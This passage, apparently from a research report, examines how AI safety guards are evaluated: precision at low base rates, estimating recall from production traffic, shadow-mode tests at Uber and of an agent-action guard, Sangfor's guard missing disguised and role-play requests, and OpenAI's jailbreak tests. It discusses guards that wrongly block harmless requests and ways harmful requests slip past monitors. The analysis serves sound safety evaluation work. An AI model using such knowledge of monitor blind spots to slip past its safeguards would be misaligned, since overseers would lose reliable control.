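Real conversations also look different from test prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of items from traditional evaluations. Those evaluations covered subjects such as coding and maths, not harmful requests, and their exam-like format often made them easy to recognise. But a guard trained on benchmark prompts could also learn what such prompts look like, which would help it on other benchmarks but not in real use.

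The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts doesn't show that the same method would work for evaluating guards. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that consistently missed polite help with fraud would have lowered both the forecast and the measured rate, and the forecast would still have looked accurate. A guard's developer needs to measure such misses, which requires people, or at least a much better classifier, to label messages that the guard let through.

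The failure rates aren't base rates for harmful requests either, because they count only requests that led to a bad reply and leave out the many harmful requests that the models refuse. A few failures, such as a sexual reply to an innocent prompt, may not have begun with a harmful request.

### What a rare harm does to precision

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and both rates are the same wherever it runs. The table compares 100,000 messages from a balanced test with 100,000 from real traffic in which 0.1% are harmful, which is close to the rate at which GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content.

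| | Balanced test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 50,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages caught | 45,000 | 90 |
| Harmless messages | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

On the balanced test, about one flag in 90 is a mistake. In real traffic, eleven out of twelve are. With recall $R$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, precision is

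$$P = \frac{Rb}{Rb + f(1-b)}$$

Samples of real messages can differ just as much. The same guard would have a precision of about 87% at ToxicChat's base rate and 76% at the rate in OpenAI's 2022 random sample.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the system sends them to a slower, more accurate classifier, the guard is useful because it leaves that classifier only 1,089 of the 100,000 messages to check. If the system refuses them, it refuses 999 harmless messages to stop 90 harmful ones.

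For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts can't reliably distinguish 0.09% from 1%. To be 95% confident of the lower rate, the tester would need about 3,300 harmless messages with no false alarms. Those messages would also have to include legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's internal activity and found that a low rate of false blocks on one benchmark didn't carry over to such requests.

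The false-alarm rate is easy to estimate from real traffic because almost every message is harmless. In the example, the guard flags 1.09% of all messages, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. A company can therefore use the share of messages flagged as a close upper estimate of the false-alarm rate, without labelling any messages.

Recall is much harder to measure. To estimate a recall of 90% to within ten percentage points, a company needs about 35 harmful messages. At a base rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 35,000 random messages to find them. They could read far fewer by sampling more heavily from messages that another classifier scores as likely to be harmful, then weighting the results. A message with a one in 50 chance of selection, for instance, would count as 50 messages. The estimate remains uncertain for harmful messages that every classifier scores as unlikely to be harmful,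 because the sample contains few of them.

### Guards tested on production traffic

Uber has published one of the few tests of an input guard on production queries. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guard for the company's customer-facing agents. The guard checks each request against a written list of what the agent is for, and can block harmless requests on other subjects as well as attacks. Before turning on blocking, Uber ran the guard in shadow mode, where it classified live requests while the agent answered them as usual. The team used the results to find legitimate requests missing from the list.

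To choose a model for the guard, the researchers tested five candidates on three sets of legitimate queries that represented production traffic, one set of off-topic queries, and one set of attacks. The table shows the share of queries each model approved in four of the five sets.

| Model | Most frequent queries | Random queries | Off-topic queries | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 100% | 99% | 5% | 15% |
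| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99% | 96% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 83% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 67% | 5% | 11% |

The model that Uber deployed let through more attacks than any of the other four. Qwen3-8B let through half as many but would have blocked 7% of random legitimate queries, seven times as many as the deployed model. Qwen3-VL-30B was a closer competitor, but Uber rejected it partly because it exceeded the company's time limit of about a tenth of a second. If Uber had tested only on harmful prompts, it would have chosen a guard that blocked far more legitimate queries.

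Pal and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark of mostly synthetic messages, where their best version wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless ones. The deployed model wrongly blocked at most 1% of Uber's legitimate queries. The benchmark covered different agents, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a false-alarm rate can differ between a synthetic test and production queries.

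Uber's figures are weak evidence of recall in use, because the attacks came from a test set, not a labelled sample of live traffic. Pal and colleagues describe the error rates in production as very low but give no numbers. The guard's task is also easier than guarding a general assistant, because it can block anything unrelated to the agent's purpose, whereas ChatGPT's users can legitimately ask about almost any subject.

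Shadow mode can also compare two guards on the same traffic. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on Nous, a guard that checks AI agents' actions rather than users' messages. Nous ran beside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days and 30,204 actions, and the two agreed 99.47% of the time. Nous flagged 157 actions that the older system had allowed, and a review of a sample found that these were real problems. Nous also wrongly blocked four actions. Its developer did the review knowing its verdicts, which makes the results less reliable.

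With this design, reviewers need to read only the roughly 160 disagreements. It can show that one guard is better than another, but it can't measure either guard's recall, since nobody looks for harmful actions that both allowed. Neither study reports recall on a random sample of live messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that the model's new cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but likewise omits how much of that activity was actually harmful.

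### What a representative sample leaves out

A random sample of conversations contains few rare requests or failures. OpenAI says its simulations can detect problems only down to about one case in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Requests for help with a biological weapon might be about that rare, and a guard that missed all of them would probably score no worse on the sample. For harms like these, a developer has to write test prompts or hire people to attack the system, even though the results don't measure how often such requests occur.

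Samples of past traffic also contain only past users. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed a new version of its guard at the end of March 2026 and had needed to add 15 new threat scenarios by June, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team studied six of them, including unfamiliar ways of disguising a request and subjects such as gambling that the guard hadn't learned to treat as harmful. They built a test set for each, mostly from production traffic.

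The original guard's F1 averaged 0.58 on these six sets and 0.85 on six public benchmarks. This comparison is biased against the guard because Sangfor chose threats that had got past it. Retraining provides a more informative comparison, since it raised the average to 0.98 on the new threats but by less than 0.02 on the public benchmarks. The public scores alone would have shown almost no sign of the original weaknesses or their repair.

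The guard also flagged too little in one scenario and too much in another. It caught only 43% of harmful messages about gambling. Among messages that used role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues drew these figures from messages selected for each scenario, so they don't describe Sangfor's traffic as a whole.

A new model can also attract new kinds of misuse, since people have little reason to ask for help that the old model couldn't give. Replaying past conversations won't reveal those requests. OpenAI partly addresses this in its tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. It generated half of the prompts in each fixed test with an attacker model that it hadn't used in training. This checks whether the defences work against an unfamiliar attacker, but OpenAI still chose the attacker.

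Because of privacy rules, OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. Someone planning a serious crime might well prefer a temporary chat or an account that doesn't share data. The researchers applied the same exclusions when they checked their forecasts after release, so accurate forecasts for the included conversations aren't evidence about the excluded ones.
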